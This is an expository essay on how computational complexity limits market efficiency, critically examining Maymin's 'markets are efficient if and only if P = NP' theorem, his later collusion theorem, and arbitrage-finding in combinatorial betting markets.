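# Computational complexity limits on market efficiency

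## What market efficiency asks of a trader's computer

The efficient market hypothesis holds that the prices of stocks and other assets already reflect the available information, so nobody can expect excess profit from trading on it. Computational complexity theory studies how much time and memory a machine needs to solve a given kind of problem. It bears on the hypothesis because a price can reflect what a piece of information implies only if some trader has computed the implication. Philip Maymin's *Markets are efficient if and only if P = NP* (2009) makes the boldest claim about this connection, tying the hypothesis to the best-known open question in computer science. Other researchers have proved related limits for derivatives and betting markets. All these results concern bounded agents, meaning people, markets or machines with finite time and memory for computing, however capable they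 are otherwise.

### Prices and information

The standard wording of the hypothesis comes from the economist Eugene Fama's *Efficient Capital Markets* (1970), which called a market efficient if its prices always "fully reflect" the available information. Fama sorted the evidence by the type of information considered. The weak form of the hypothesis considers only past prices, and if it holds, no pattern in them would be worth trading on. The semi-strong form adds other information that is obviously public, such as annual earnings and stock splits. The strong form adds private information, so that even a company's insiders could not profit from what they know. Competition drives all three forms. If a signal shows that an asset will be worth more than its price, traders buy it, and they keep bidding until the price reflects the signal, as an article from Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's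 business school, explains.

"Fully reflect" has no testable content by itself, as Fama pointed out, so he restated the idea in terms of expected returns. Let Φ stand for a body of information, r for the return that an asset turns out to earn, and r* for the return that investors require for bearing its risk. The market is efficient with respect to Φ if

E[r − r* | Φ] = 0

Given all the information in Φ, the expected surplus over the required return is zero. Any trading rule that uses only Φ therefore has an expected surplus of zero too.

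Nobody observes r*, so a test of efficiency is always also a test of some model of required returns. When the test fails, the market may be inefficient or the model may be wrong. Fama (1991) called this the joint-hypothesis problem in *Efficient Capital Markets*, a sequel to his earlier paper of the same title. He reviewed estimates that up to 40% of the variance of two- to ten-year stock returns was predictable. That could mean that prices swing irrationally, or that investors require higher returns in some business conditions than in others. Fama leaned towards the second explanation but conceded that the tests could probably never establish it. Any evidence that real traders have failed to do some piece of computing is ambiguous in the same way.

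The definition of market efficiency must also account for costs. Under Michael Jensen's 1978 definition, reproduced in *A Modern Approach to the Efficient-Market Hypothesis* (2013), a market is efficient with respect to a body of information if nobody can earn economic profits by trading on it. Economic profits are "risk adjusted returns net of all costs," so a mispricing that costs more to find than it pays does not violate efficiency. In 1991, Fama accepted this as more sensible than the strict version, which assumes that information and trading are free. He described the strict version as surely false but useful as a benchmark.

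Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1980 that the strict version is also self-defeating when information is costly. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* models a risky asset whose return has one part that a trader can observe by paying a cost c and another part that nobody can observe. Traders who pay buy when the news is good, which raises the price, so traders who have not paid can learn something from the price. The more traders pay, the more the price reveals and the less any of them gains by paying. If the price revealed everything, nobody would pay. But if nobody paid, the price would reveal nothing, and someone would gain by paying, provided c is not too high. A perfectly efficient market therefore has no equilibrium. The model does have an equilibrium if the supply of the asset varies randomly, because traders who have not paid then cannot infer the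 information exactly from the price. Grossman and Stiglitz called this "an equilibrium degree of disequilibrium". In their worked example, 1 − ρ² = (exp(2ac) − 1)/q, where ρ² is the squared correlation between the price and the costly observation, a is the traders' aversion to risk, and q is the variance of the observable part of the return divided by the variance of the rest. The left side measures how much the price fails to reveal. It rises with c, and once it reaches 1, nobody pays and the price reveals nothing.

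In that model, c is the cost of an observation, but it could equally be the cost of a computation on public information. Maymin notes that earlier finance authors counted the cost of processing information, as well as gathering it, among investors' expenses. Complexity theory adds an account of how fast the processing cost grows with the size of the problem. For some problems, it appears to grow so fast that no budget could keep up.

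Fama's notation does not account for the computation traders must do. The expression E[r − r* | Φ] denotes a number that Φ determines, whether or not anyone can calculate it. Fama listed three conditions that are together sufficient for market efficiency, namely free trading, free information, and agreement among all investors on what the information implies for prices. The third condition assumes that investors can do the computing needed to work out those implications. Fama also wrote that a market can be efficient when investors disagree, as long as none of them consistently evaluates the information better than the evaluations reflected in market prices. This requirement is hard to guarantee when traders have limited computing power, because one with a better algorithm might consistently make better evaluations.

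### Finding an answer and checking one

Complexity theorists count an algorithm's steps as a function of n, the length of its input. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Theorists formally treat such algorithms, which include the standard ones for sorting a list, as feasible. Exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, is faster than any polynomial. When n is 50, n³ is 125,000 and 2ⁿ is about a million billion.

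The knapsack problem illustrates the difference. Suppose a trader has $50,000 to spend and can choose from six blocks of shares, each of which must be bought whole or not at all.

| Block | Cost | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| A | $31,000 | $4,000 |
| B | $26,000 | $3,200 |
| C | $24,000 | $2,900 |
| D | $17,000 | $2,000 |
| E | $13,000 | $1,500 |
| F | $9,000 | $1,000 |

Can the trader stay within the budget and expect to gain at least $6,100? Yes, by buying B and C, which cost exactly $50,000 and gain exactly $6,100. Checking this takes two additions. The natural shortcut, buying the block with the best gain per dollar and then the next best that still fits, yields A and D, which cost $48,000 and gain only $6,000.

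Finding the pair without a hint takes more work. The obvious way to be sure of finding it is to try every selection. Each block is either in or out, so six blocks allow 2⁶ = 64 selections. Each additional block doubles the number, and thirty blocks allow about a billion. With 100 blocks, a computer that tried a billion selections a second would need about 40 trillion years, and a computer a thousand times faster could handle only ten more blocks in the same time.

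P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. The knapsack question belongs to NP because a list of the chosen blocks serves as the proof. If the trader holds out for $6,200, the answer is no, and for a large set of blocks nobody knows a short way to prove a "no" answer in general. Every problem in P is also in NP. The P versus NP question is whether every problem in NP is also in P. According to Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, the question was publicly unsettled in late November 2026, and most computer scientists expect the answer to be no.

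Theorists compare problems using reductions, which are fast translations of one problem into another. For example, the subset-sum problem is to decide whether some of the numbers in a list of whole numbers add up to exactly T. To translate it into knapsack, we turn each number into a block of shares whose cost and gain both equal that number, and set both the budget and the target gain to T. A selection that costs at most T and gains at least T must add up to exactly T. A fast method for knapsack would therefore give a fast method for subset sum, so knapsack is at least as hard. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP.

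Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that satisfiability is NP-complete, meaning that it is in NP and every problem in NP can be reduced to it in polynomial time. Satisfiability asks whether some way of setting the n variables in a logical formula to true or false makes the whole formula true. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ attempts. The following year, Richard Karp used a network of reductions to show that many other problems, including knapsack, are also NP-complete. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem would yield one for everything in NP, and P would equal NP. To show that a market task is hard, one reduces a known NP-hard problem to that task. A reduction in the other direction would show only that the task is no harder than the known problem.

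NP-hardness is a worst-case property. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem correctly, but most instances could still be easy. The six blocks above are an easy instance, because a table with a row for each block and a column for each budget from $0 to $50,000, in $1,000 steps, gives the best possible gain after about 300 entries. The table becomes too large when the costs are long numbers with no common step, because a 30-digit budget takes only one line to write but can require 10³⁰ columns.

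A problem is hard on average if no polynomial-time algorithm can solve typical instances of it, generated at random in a specified way. This is a stronger property than worst-case hardness, and P ≠ NP is not known to imply it. Arora, Barak and colleagues distinguish the two in *Computational Intractability and Asymmetric Information in Financial Derivatives* when they discuss the problem of finding an unusually dense part of a network. That problem is NP-complete, but it is a separate conjecture that the problem stays hard when the dense part is planted in an otherwise random network. The average case usually matters more to a trader, because a proof that some conceivable market is hard to price doesn't show that an ordinary one is.

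### Public facts with unknown consequences

A trader can have all the relevant facts and still not know what they imply. Slides by the computer scientist Rong Ge, on his work with Arora and colleagues, illustrate this with two contracts. Under the first, the seller pays the buyer $1 million if the Dow Jones index is above 11,000 a year from today. For a buyer who is indifferent to risk, the fair price is $1 million times the probability of that event. Under the second, the seller pays $1 million if the value of the Dow a year from today matches the first five digits of a factor of a 10,000-digit number printed in the contract. The same formula gives the fair price, but to apply it the buyer has to know which values of the Dow trigger the payment, which requires factoring the number.

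Suppose, for illustration, that the number is the product of two primes of about 5,000 digits each, and that the most likely values of the Dow each have a chance of about 1 in 5,000. Ignoring the number's trivial factors, 1 and itself, someone who knows the primes can price the contract with simple arithmetic. A prime adds about $200 if its first digits fall among those likely values, and almost nothing if they lie far outside them. Someone who doesn't know the primes can only average over the possibilities. If all first five digits from 10000 to 99999 seem equally likely, each prime has a 1-in-90,000 chance of matching a five-digit Dow, which gives a reasonable but very probably wrong price of about $22.

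The two traders have the same information by Claude Shannon's measure, which counts the uncertainty that remains after a message, because the number determines its prime factors. Fama's three forms do not settle whether those factors count as public information. The number is public, so a price that fully reflected public information would reflect its factors too, yet the person who multiplied the primes together can profit from them like any insider. Cryptographers call such a secret a trapdoor, meaning that it makes the problem easy only for whoever built it. Jensen's definition works better here. At $22, the builder can profit, but a trader who would first have to factor the number cannot, because the computing would cost vastly more than the contract could return.

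Anyone else is unlikely to be able to factor a ten-thousand-digit number with conventional computers. *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that in September 2026 an engineer at the AI company Anthropic used its Claude model to help factor a 270-digit number by coordinating computing capacity, without a new algorithm. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) still put RSA-2048, which has only 617 digits, out of reach of conventional computers. Shor's algorithm would factor numbers in polynomial time, but it needs a quantum computer that no one has yet built.

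These are limits on what is publicly known. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports a statement by US agencies that AI firms had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use, but that these posed no immediate and widespread threat. *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (Tangermann, 2026) notes that, as of December 3, 2026, no AI company had announced a method that cracks RSA, an encryption scheme that relies on factoring being hard. The contract also rests on a different assumption from P ≠ NP. If P equalled NP, factoring would be easy, but someone could find a fast way to factor without settling P versus NP, because nobody has shown factoring to be NP-complete.

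### Efficient relative to whom

The builder of the number and everyone else can be right to treat the same $22 quote differently. A definition from the study of advanced AI allows for this. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, set it out on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. Under this definition, an agent is epistemically efficient relative to an observer, within some domain, if the observer cannot predict the direction of the errors in the agent's estimates.

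An efficient estimate can be wrong, but observers can't predict its error. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* gives the example of a superintelligence estimating the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. The superintelligence may not know the exact number, but a human observer should not expect to know in advance that its estimate will be 10% too high. Any reasoning that led the observer to that correction would also be available to the superintelligence, which could make the correction itself. The model for this idea is the short-term pricing of heavily traded stocks. These prices can be badly wrong and can fall sharply, but nobody can reliably predict 10% moves in S&P 500 companies a month ahead.

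A comment below the article turns this into a short proof by contradiction. Suppose the agent corrects every bias it knows about and predicts its own remaining errors better than humans can. If a human could predict one of those errors, so could the agent, and it would already have corrected it. The factoring contract shows where the second assumption can fail. Whoever built the number can tell whether a quote of $22 is too high or too low, even if the agent quoting it is far more intelligent in every other respect. The agent may know how to correct the quote but lack the time to do it. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's definition, which is relative to an observer, so the agent can be efficient on that contract relative to billions of people but not relative to the person who built the number.

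A definition in *Pricing and Valuation under the Real-World Measure* (2013) makes market efficiency relative to traders' forecasting models and "search technologies" as well as their information. In *A Computational View of Market Efficiency* (2018), Hasanhodzic, Lo and Viola go further and propose that a market be called efficient only with respect to a stated quantity of resources, such as time or memory. It is efficient in this sense if no strategy using only those resources makes a profit. A hedge fund with powerful computers might then make money in a market that looks efficient to a day trader.

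"A Computational View of Market Efficiency" proves that the choice of resources can matter, using a toy market. Let prices move in cycles of four days. On each of the first three days, the price goes up or down by 1 on the toss of a fair coin. On the fourth day, the move is the product of the previous three, counting a rise as +1 and a fall as −1. To a trader who remembers only the last two days, every move, including the fourth, looks like a coin toss, so that trader cannot beat the market. A trader who remembers three days can multiply the last three moves together every day and bet on the result. Those bets break even on average on the first three days of the cycle and win every time on the fourth. For any memory length m, a similar market with longer cycles is efficient for traders who remember m days and inefficient for traders who remember one day more. The proof needs no assumption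 about P and NP.

The example uses memory as a crude stand-in for all the ways traders' computers can differ, and a four-day cycle is much simpler than the stock market. But it shows that asking whether a market is efficient is incomplete without specifying for whom, on which questions, and with how much computing. The same applies to asking whether a forecaster or a machine is efficient.

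## The proof that markets are efficient if and only if P = NP

Maymin's theorem states that markets are weak-form efficient if P = NP and inefficient otherwise. It makes no allowance for differences between traders. Maymin, then at NYU's Polytechnic Institute, circulated a first version in December 2009, and the paper appeared in 2011 in the first issue of *Algorithmic Finance*. Maymin, who was the journal's managing editor, wrote in *A New Kind of Finance* (2012) that the paper had prompted the journal's creation.

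The paper has two main arguments. One equates the search for a profitable trading rule with the knapsack problem, and the other uses trading orders to make a market solve logic problems. Both have gaps that invalidate the proof, although a corrected version of the knapsack argument shows that one natural search through past prices is NP-hard.

### From trading rules to knapsack

Maymin accepts that a price pattern disappears once enough traders know about it, but he questions the assumption that they find it immediately. Suppose the record consists of n past price changes, each up or down. On each day a trader could have been long (holding the asset), short (betting on a fall) or out of the market, which allows 3ⁿ sequences of positions. Checking what one sequence would have earned takes a single pass through the record, but trying them all takes exponential time.

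This count is only for intuition. One of the 3ⁿ sequences was long on every up day and short on every down day, and nobody needs a search to find it. It also gives no guidance about tomorrow. Maymin therefore defines a technical strategy as a fixed rule that looks at the last t moves and outputs a position:

S: {0,1}ᵗ → {−1, 0, +1}

Here 1 and 0 stand for up and down moves in the input, and the outputs mean short, out and long. The number t is the lookback window. Because the rule is fixed, the same t moves must always lead to the same position. For simplicity, Maymin considers only rules whose positions are either long or out.

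The question is then whether any such rule would have earned more than some amount K on the historical record. K is the profit that counts as significant under a chosen model of required returns, after an allowance for luck. The joint-hypothesis problem remains but is less visible, because the choice of model is built into K.

There are 2ᵗ possible patterns of t moves, and a rule can be long or out after each, so there are 2 to the power 2ᵗ rules. (Maymin's paper gives 2ᵗ⁺¹, which is too few. A window of three days already allows 256 rules, not 16.) But Maymin himself found that with only one asset, nobody has to try them all. Take a window of two days and the ten moves up, up, down, up, up, down, up, up, down, up:

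| Last two moves | Moves that followed | Total | Best position |
|---|---|---|---|
| up, up | down, down, down | −3 | out |
| up, down | up, up, up | +3 | long |
| down, up | up, up | +2 | long |

The best rule earns 5. Finding it only requires adding up, in one pass, what followed each pattern, because the choice for one pattern doesn't affect the others. The one-asset question is therefore in P, and Maymin accepts that a market with a single asset could be efficient even if P ≠ NP.

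Maymin arrives at the knapsack problem by adding more assets and a budget. The same rule now applies to every asset, and investors can't borrow, so the assets they buy must cost no more than B in total. Buying on one pattern therefore leaves less money for the others. Each pattern becomes a knapsack item whose cost is the price of the asset after that pattern and whose gain is the return that followed. A rule is a selection of patterns to buy on. Maymin concludes that finding a rule that earns more than K within the budget is the same problem as knapsack, so investors can solve it quickly if and only if P = NP.

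Maymin also assumes that t grows in proportion to n, for example as n/20, reasoning that investors with twice as much data would want to test rules that look back twice as far. If t stayed fixed, the set of patterns would stop growing once all 2ᵗ of them had appeared, and a longer record would not make the search harder. He argues that if P ≠ NP, the number of strategies will eventually exceed what all the computers on earth can check, and profitable patterns will remain. If P = NP, investors can check every strategy and trade the patterns away.

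### Testing the knapsack argument

Proving that the trading question is hard requires a reduction from knapsack to trading. The reduction must turn any list of costs and gains into a price record that produces it. Maymin's up-or-down returns make this impossible. The gain from a pattern is the number of rises that followed it minus the number of falls, so it can't exceed the length of the record, but hard knapsack instances need gains with many digits.

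With gains this small, a table solves the problem quickly even if the prices have many digits. The table has a column for each possible total gain, and each entry records the cheapest selection that reaches that gain. Computer scientists call this method dynamic programming. With m assets and n moves each, at most mn patterns occur and the total gain is at most mn, so the table needs no more than (mn)² entries. For ten assets and 5,000 days, that is 2.5 billion entries, which a laptop can fill in minutes. Maymin's version of the knapsack problem is therefore in P, whether or not P = NP.

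The argument would still fail in practice if it measured returns in dollars and cents instead of counting moves. The knapsack problem is hard only when the numbers get longer as the number of items grows, and exchange prices have few digits. Traders could also accept slightly less than the maximum. With N items that each fit the budget, rounding every gain down to a multiple of 1/(100N) of the largest gain lowers the best total by at most 1%, and the table then needs only about 100N³ entries.

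The assumption about t causes a different problem. A record of n moves contains only n − t windows of t moves that are followed by another move, so at most n − t patterns can affect a rule's past profit on one asset. For example, 20 years of daily data contain about 5,000 moves. With t = n/20 = 250, there are about 2 × 10⁷⁵ possible patterns, but at most 4,750 of them can affect that profit.

If the moves were random, each of those 4,750 patterns would almost certainly occur only once. The best rule would then be to buy after every pattern that happened to precede a rise, which is the hindsight strategy that Maymin fixed the window to exclude. For patterns to repeat regularly, t has to be smaller than the base-2 logarithm of n, which is about 12 here. But then the number of possible patterns is smaller than n, so it does not grow exponentially with n.

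Maymin's budget constraint is also unrealistic. Knapsack imposes a single limit on all the selected patterns together, but an investor who buys after one pattern in March and then sells can spend the same money after another pattern in June. The constraint should instead be that the assets the rule buys on any one date cost no more than B.

This corrected problem is hard. Suppose there are two assets and the budget covers one share at a time. If two patterns ever appear on the same day, one in each asset, they clash, because no rule can buy on both. The patterns can be drawn as points in a network, with a link between each pair that clashes. Choosing the best rule then means choosing the most valuable set of points with no links among them. Finding the largest such set in an arbitrary network, known as the independent-set problem, is NP-hard.

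One can also build a price record for any network. Each point gets its own code of ups and downs, always followed by a rise. For each link, the two assets show the codes of the linked points on the same day, at prices that let the budget cover either asset but not both. Extra days make every code appear equally often, and the assets are too expensive to buy at all other times. A much better set of points then corresponds exactly to a more profitable rule. The prices can be small numbers, and t needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of points. So Maymin was right that a budget can make the search for the best rule NP-hard, although his own reduction doesn't show it.

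A rule that did well in the past may earn nothing in the future, so its existence doesn't show that the market is inefficient. Suppose each day's move is the toss of a fair coin and investors require no return for risk. Past prices then don't help predict the next move, so the market is weak-form efficient whether or not P = NP, even if finding the best past rule is hard. Yet with 5,000 moves and a 250-day window, the best rule in hindsight would have caught all of the roughly 2,400 rises. A market can also be inefficient when the search is easy. In the four-day cycle that Hasanhodzic, Lo and Viola constructed, finding the profitable rule takes almost no computing, yet the market is inefficient for anyone who can remember three days.

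Maymin answers that K already includes the correction for luck. He acknowledges that under some models K is so high that no rule can pass. A K that high is right for the coin-toss market, but an investor who knows this has no reason to search.

The claim that P = NP would make markets efficient has a simpler gap. P = NP would mean that fast algorithms exist for these problems, but traders would still have to discover one, run it, and have enough capital to move prices. Before the discovery, the market would contain as many unexploited patterns as it would if P ≠ NP.

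### Programming the market

Maymin's other argument describes how a trader could use an efficient market as a computer. He calls it the converse, but it supports the same direction that the knapsack argument was supposed to cover, that efficient markets would imply P = NP. It requires prices to reflect the public record of orders as well as past prices, which goes beyond weak-form efficiency.

The method relies on order-cancels-order trades, which are lists of alternative orders where executing one automatically cancels the rest. Maymin needs lists that cover up to three different securities. Exchanges didn't offer these when he wrote, but he saw no reason why they couldn't within a few decades.

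The problem to solve is 3-SAT, a restricted form of satisfiability that is also NP-complete. A 3-SAT formula is a series of clauses joined by AND, and each clause consists of three variables or negated variables joined by OR. Maymin's example has two clauses:

(a OR b OR not-c) AND (a OR not-b OR d)

Each variable becomes a security. A plain variable becomes an order to buy and a negated one an order to sell, so the formula turns into two lists:

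1. Buy A, buy B, or sell C.
2. Buy A, sell B, or buy D.

Each order is for the smallest tradable lot, at the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer. The trader submits both lists at the same time, waits for a fixed period, cancels whatever remains and closes any positions. Maymin reasons that if one order from every list can be executed at a guaranteed profit, an efficient market ought to find the way to do it. For instance, buying A twice executes one order from each list. This corresponds to setting a to true, which satisfies the formula whatever the values of the other variables.

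But the market could also complete the lists by buying B for the first clause and selling B for the second. This doesn't give a solution to the formula, since b can't be both true and false. The orders allow it because each list cancels only its own alternatives. For example, no setting satisfies all eight clauses that contain a, b and c with every combination of negations, since each setting makes exactly one clause false. Yet the market can easily complete the corresponding orders by buying A for the four clauses that contain a and selling A for the four that contain not-a. Whoever takes the other side of these trades ends up with no net position in A, so this may even be the most convenient outcome.

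Unexecuted orders would be just as hard to interpret, since they could mean that the formula has no solution, that the market needs more time, or that nobody wanted to trade at those prices. Maymin also doesn't explain where the guaranteed profit comes from. A trader who takes one of the orders earns nothing extra for completing the others consistently.

A better design would be a contract that pays only for a consistent set of trades. That would amount to a prize for solving the formula, and it is unclear why traders in an efficient market should be able to win it. In the comments on Quantum Pontiff's *Efficient markets and P vs. NP*, a post on a quantum computing blog, one reader compared the argument to the fallacy that demand creates supply, since offering a reward for a computation doesn't make anyone able to perform it.

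Another reader of Quantum Pontiff suggested a derivative that pays a bonus if a particular computer program eventually halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every program, and a proof that P = NP wouldn't change that. If an efficient market had to price every such contract correctly, no market could be efficient even if P = NP, and Maymin's "if and only if" would fail. If an efficient market has to reflect only what traders can feasibly compute, it doesn't have to solve hard 3-SAT formulas, and Maymin's construction fails. I see no interpretation of efficiency under which both halves of the theorem hold.

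### Replies and later work

One objection Maymin anticipated is that practical algorithms often solve NP-hard problems approximately. He responded that approximation has little value in finance, because knowing that 99% of strategies fail isn't enough when the remaining 1% could be very profitable. But this confuses the share of strategies an algorithm rules out with the share of the profit it finds. The rounding method for knapsack guarantees at least 99% of the best possible profit, so an exact solution could add very little.

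The response works better for the corrected problem with a budget on each date. A participant in a 2012 discussion of Maymin's paper on the forum Hacker News noted that some NP-hard problems can be approximated as closely as anyone likes, while others, including clique, have no sensible approximation. Clique is the independent-set problem with linked and unlinked pairs swapped. So in the worst case, even a roughly optimal rule might be infeasible to find.

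Another objection is that P might equal NP with an algorithm too slow to use, such as one taking n¹⁰⁰ steps. Maymin replies that computing power grows exponentially, so it would eventually overtake any polynomial. The wait could be very long. Suppose that traders' computers perform 10³⁰ steps a year and double their speed annually, while the record starts at 5,000 moves and grows by 252 a year. The computers would need about 1,800 years to catch up with n¹⁰⁰, and by then they would have to perform around 10⁵⁶⁵ steps a year, whereas the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

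Exponential growth in computing could also keep up with some exponential searches. If t increased by one day every two years, and each extra day doubled the work, computers that doubled in speed every year would outpace the growth in work. With daily data and t = n/20, the work would grow about 6,000-fold a year, and the same computers would fall behind. Whether traders keep up therefore depends on the growth rates and the exponents as well as on whether P = NP.

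Maymin also considered Jensen's definition, which allows for the cost of searching. He argued that students, hobbyists and day traders search at no cost, or even at a negative cost because they enjoy it or learn from it. That is plausible for a search that fits on a home computer. But an exponential search soon outgrows one, and then, as another commenter on Maymin's paper objected, hobbyists have to pay for computing time like everyone else.

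Most of the detailed criticism I can point to comes from such online discussions. In the Marginal Revolution post *Claims that some people find very interesting* (2010), an economics blogger wrote that points like Maymin's "seem to be rediscovered every ten years or so" and that he was never sure what to make of them. Several academics accepted the theorem and built on it.

Da Costa and Doria (2016) argue in *On the O'Donnell Algorithm for NP-Complete Problems* that "almost efficient" markets, in which traders can obtain the relevant information in almost polynomial time, may exist even if P ≠ NP. Their argument uses a 1979 algorithm that goes through a list of all polynomial-time programs. It runs each program on the given formula and checks the output, stopping when it finds values for the variables that satisfy the formula. If P ≠ NP, every program on the list eventually fails on some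 formula. But if the early programs first fail only on astronomically long formulas, the algorithm never has to go far down the list. Its running time is then the input length raised to an exponent that grows extremely slowly.

For the failures to be so rare, roughly, P ≠ NP has to be true but unprovable in primitive recursive arithmetic, a weak formal system for reasoning about whole numbers. I doubt that this is enough. A weak system can fail to prove a statement even when all the counterexamples the statement implies are small, because it may also be unable to prove that they are small. In any case, the algorithm would be useless to traders, because a good 1,000-bit program could have around 2¹⁰⁰⁰ others ahead of it on the list.

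Doria and Cosenza (2016) presented the same result in a chapter called "A Beautiful Theorem". They represent a market as a logical formula and define it as efficient if a polynomial-time algorithm can identify the successful sequences of trades. This makes the link to P versus NP much tighter, but it does so by building fast computation into the definition of efficiency, which no longer depends on whether anyone could expect excess profit.

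In *Pragmatic Information, Computation, and the Efficient Market Hypothesis*, Weinberger (2026) treated efficiency as relative to a participant's computing power, as Hasanhodzic, Lo and Viola had. He also proved that processing the systems that large brokers use to route orders is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and it contains all of NP. On his account, markets are normally efficient in this relative sense, which is nearly the opposite of Maymin's conclusion.

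### The companion theorem on competition

In *Markets are competitive if and only if P ≠ NP* (February 2026), Maymin extended his theorem to collusion, in which firms agree to keep prices high instead of competing. He starts from the observation that colluding firms have to notice when one of them cheats. If they can't, each will quietly cut its price to win customers, and the agreement will collapse.

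In his model, firms see everyone's prices and sales after each period, but not the underlying state of demand. Poor sales might mean that a rival has cheated or that customers are buying less. The collusion detection problem is to decide whether some state of demand, together with random noise, could explain the observed prices and sales if every firm had kept to the agreement.

Maymin proves that this problem is NP-hard by reducing 3-SAT to it. Each clause of the formula becomes a firm with one product, and each setting of the n variables becomes a possible state of demand, so there are 2ⁿ states. All the firms agree to charge the same price regardless of demand. A firm sells one extra unit if the current state satisfies its clause, and the noise is always less than half a unit. Suppose every firm reports the extra sale. A state of demand can explain this only if it satisfies every clause,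 so deciding whether an innocent explanation exists means deciding whether the formula has a solution.

The reduction is valid for the problem as Maymin defines it, but the hard part has little to do with catching cheats. The firms have agreed on one price and can see what everyone charges, so they can immediately spot a firm that undercuts the others without analyzing demand. If nobody has cheated, the sales came from some actual state of demand, so an innocent explanation must exist. The formulas without solutions correspond to sales figures that this market could never produce under the agreement.

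Maymin recognises that NP-hardness is not enough to show that collusion fails, so he adds Assumption 6. It requires that no polynomial-time algorithm, even one that uses random numbers, can solve the detection problem with probability above ½ + ν(n), where n is the size of the market's description and ν(n) shrinks faster than 1 over any fixed power of n. So in the market under study, any such algorithm must do practically no better than guessing.

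This is an average-case assumption, and Maymin acknowledges that it is stronger than P ≠ NP. His title is too strong, because P ≠ NP alone does not support his conclusion that markets are competitive. The assumption must also specify how often firms cheat, because if they always comply, an algorithm that always answers "nobody cheated" is never wrong.

Maymin argues that the assumption holds for almost all possible demand structures, and that the exceptions have special features, such as products whose sales don't affect one another. But he only conjectures that his list of exceptions is complete. His NP-hardness proof shows that some instances are hard but can't show that nearly all are.

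Maymin concludes from the two theorems that no market can be both informationally efficient and competitive. He reasons that efficiency requires P = NP by the 2011 theorem, and that competition requires P ≠ NP by the new one. He didn't prove the second step, because if P = NP, his theorem makes collusion only one possible equilibrium for sufficiently patient firms. Charging the competitive price in every period is also an equilibrium, so competition could survive.

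Maymin restricts the result to markets that satisfy Assumption 6, which makes the new theorem redundant. The assumption can't hold if P = NP, so it already implies P ≠ NP. The 2011 theorem would then rule out efficiency by itself, whether or not the market was competitive. The impossibility result therefore depends entirely on the 2011 proof and fails with it.

Maymin also predicts that AI will push markets towards collusion by making detection easier. He cites experiments in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and a study finding that algorithmic pricing raised margins in German petrol retailing by 9%. These findings matter for competition policy but are weak evidence that NP-hardness is a barrier to collusion. By Maymin's own account, firms can sustain nearly collusive profits with a detector that is right noticeably more than half the time, and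 simple rules such as matching the market leader's price may need no difficult computation. Marginal Revolution's *Markets are competitive if and only if P != NP* (2026) reproduced the paper's abstract with the comment "File under 'Claims…'".

### A weaker claim

Market efficiency isn't equivalent to P = NP, because a market driven by coin tosses is efficient whether or not P = NP. However, if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method can find the most profitable pattern-based rule in every possible price record when a budget applies on each date. Traders with limited computing power therefore can't be sure of finding every pattern in every conceivable market, and neither can a much more capable machine.

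This is a worst-case result about contrived records. It gives no reason to think that an actual stock's price history is hard to search, and Maymin's comparison of momentum profits across periods with more and less data can't settle whether it is. The result also doesn't imply that anyone is missing out on profits. A contributor to the discussion of Maymin's paper asked how an outsider could exploit a pattern that the whole market couldn't feasibly compute. Only someone with more computing power, a better algorithm or inside knowledge of how the pattern arose could do so. For everyone else, the market would still be efficient in Jensen's sense, even though its prices didn't reflect everything the record implied.

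## Proofs that combined bets and options are hard to price

An arbitrage is a set of trades that cannot lose money and may make some. If quoted prices allow one that is worth more than the cost of finding and trading it, the market is inefficient whatever returns investors require, so there is no need for the profit threshold that Maymin used to account for luck and risk. Computer scientists have proved that, for bets and options whose payoffs depend on many events at once, finding an arbitrage or quoting prices that leave none can be at least as hard as any problem in NP.

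### Four prices and a sure profit

Suppose a betting exchange takes bets on three events in March: the central bank cuts interest rates, the stock index rises, and the dollar falls. Each bet pays $1 if it wins and nothing if it loses, so its price works as a probability. Anyone can buy or sell at these prices:

| Bet | Price |
|---|---|
| Rate cut | $0.50 |
| Rate cut and index rises | $0.40 |
| Rate cut and dollar falls | $0.35 |
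| Index rises and dollar falls | $0.15 |

Each price looks reasonable by itself, but the four are inconsistent. The first three imply that if the bank cuts rates, the index has an 80% chance of rising and the dollar a 70% chance of falling. The chance of both, given a cut, is then at least 50%. The joint probability of all three events is therefore at least 0.25, so the fourth bet is too cheap at $0.15.

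To exploit this, a trader buys the first and fourth bets for $0.65 and sells the second and third for $0.75, which leaves $0.10 in hand. The bets then settle as follows:

| Outcome | Trader collects | Trader pays | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut, index rises, dollar falls | $2 | $2 | $0.10 |
| Cut and just one of the other two | $1 | $1 | $0.10 |
| Cut only | $1 | $0 | $1.10 |
| No cut, but both of the others | $1 | $0 | $1.10 |
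| No cut and at most one of the others | $0 | $0 | $0.10 |

Any three of the four prices are coherent, meaning that a single probability distribution over the outcomes could produce all three. A trader who compared the prices two or three at a time would find no inconsistency.

The profit exists because the prices violate an inequality that holds for every probability distribution: P(cut) + P(rise and fall) is at least P(cut and rise) + P(cut and fall). *Arbitrage Opportunities Correspond to Probability Inequality Identities* (Doty, 2026) gives a machine-checked proof that every arbitrage of this kind corresponds to such an inequality. It also turns the safety check into a problem called MaxSAT, which asks how many formulas in a list can be true together. The list contains the bets sold and the opposites of the bets bought, which here are "cut and rise", "cut and fall", "no cut", and "not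 both rise and fall". At most two of these can be true at once. The guaranteed profit is the money from sales, plus the number of bets bought, minus their cost, minus that maximum: 0.75 + 2 − 0.65 − 2 = $0.10.

Three events have only eight outcomes, so we can check them all by hand. With n events there are 2ⁿ.

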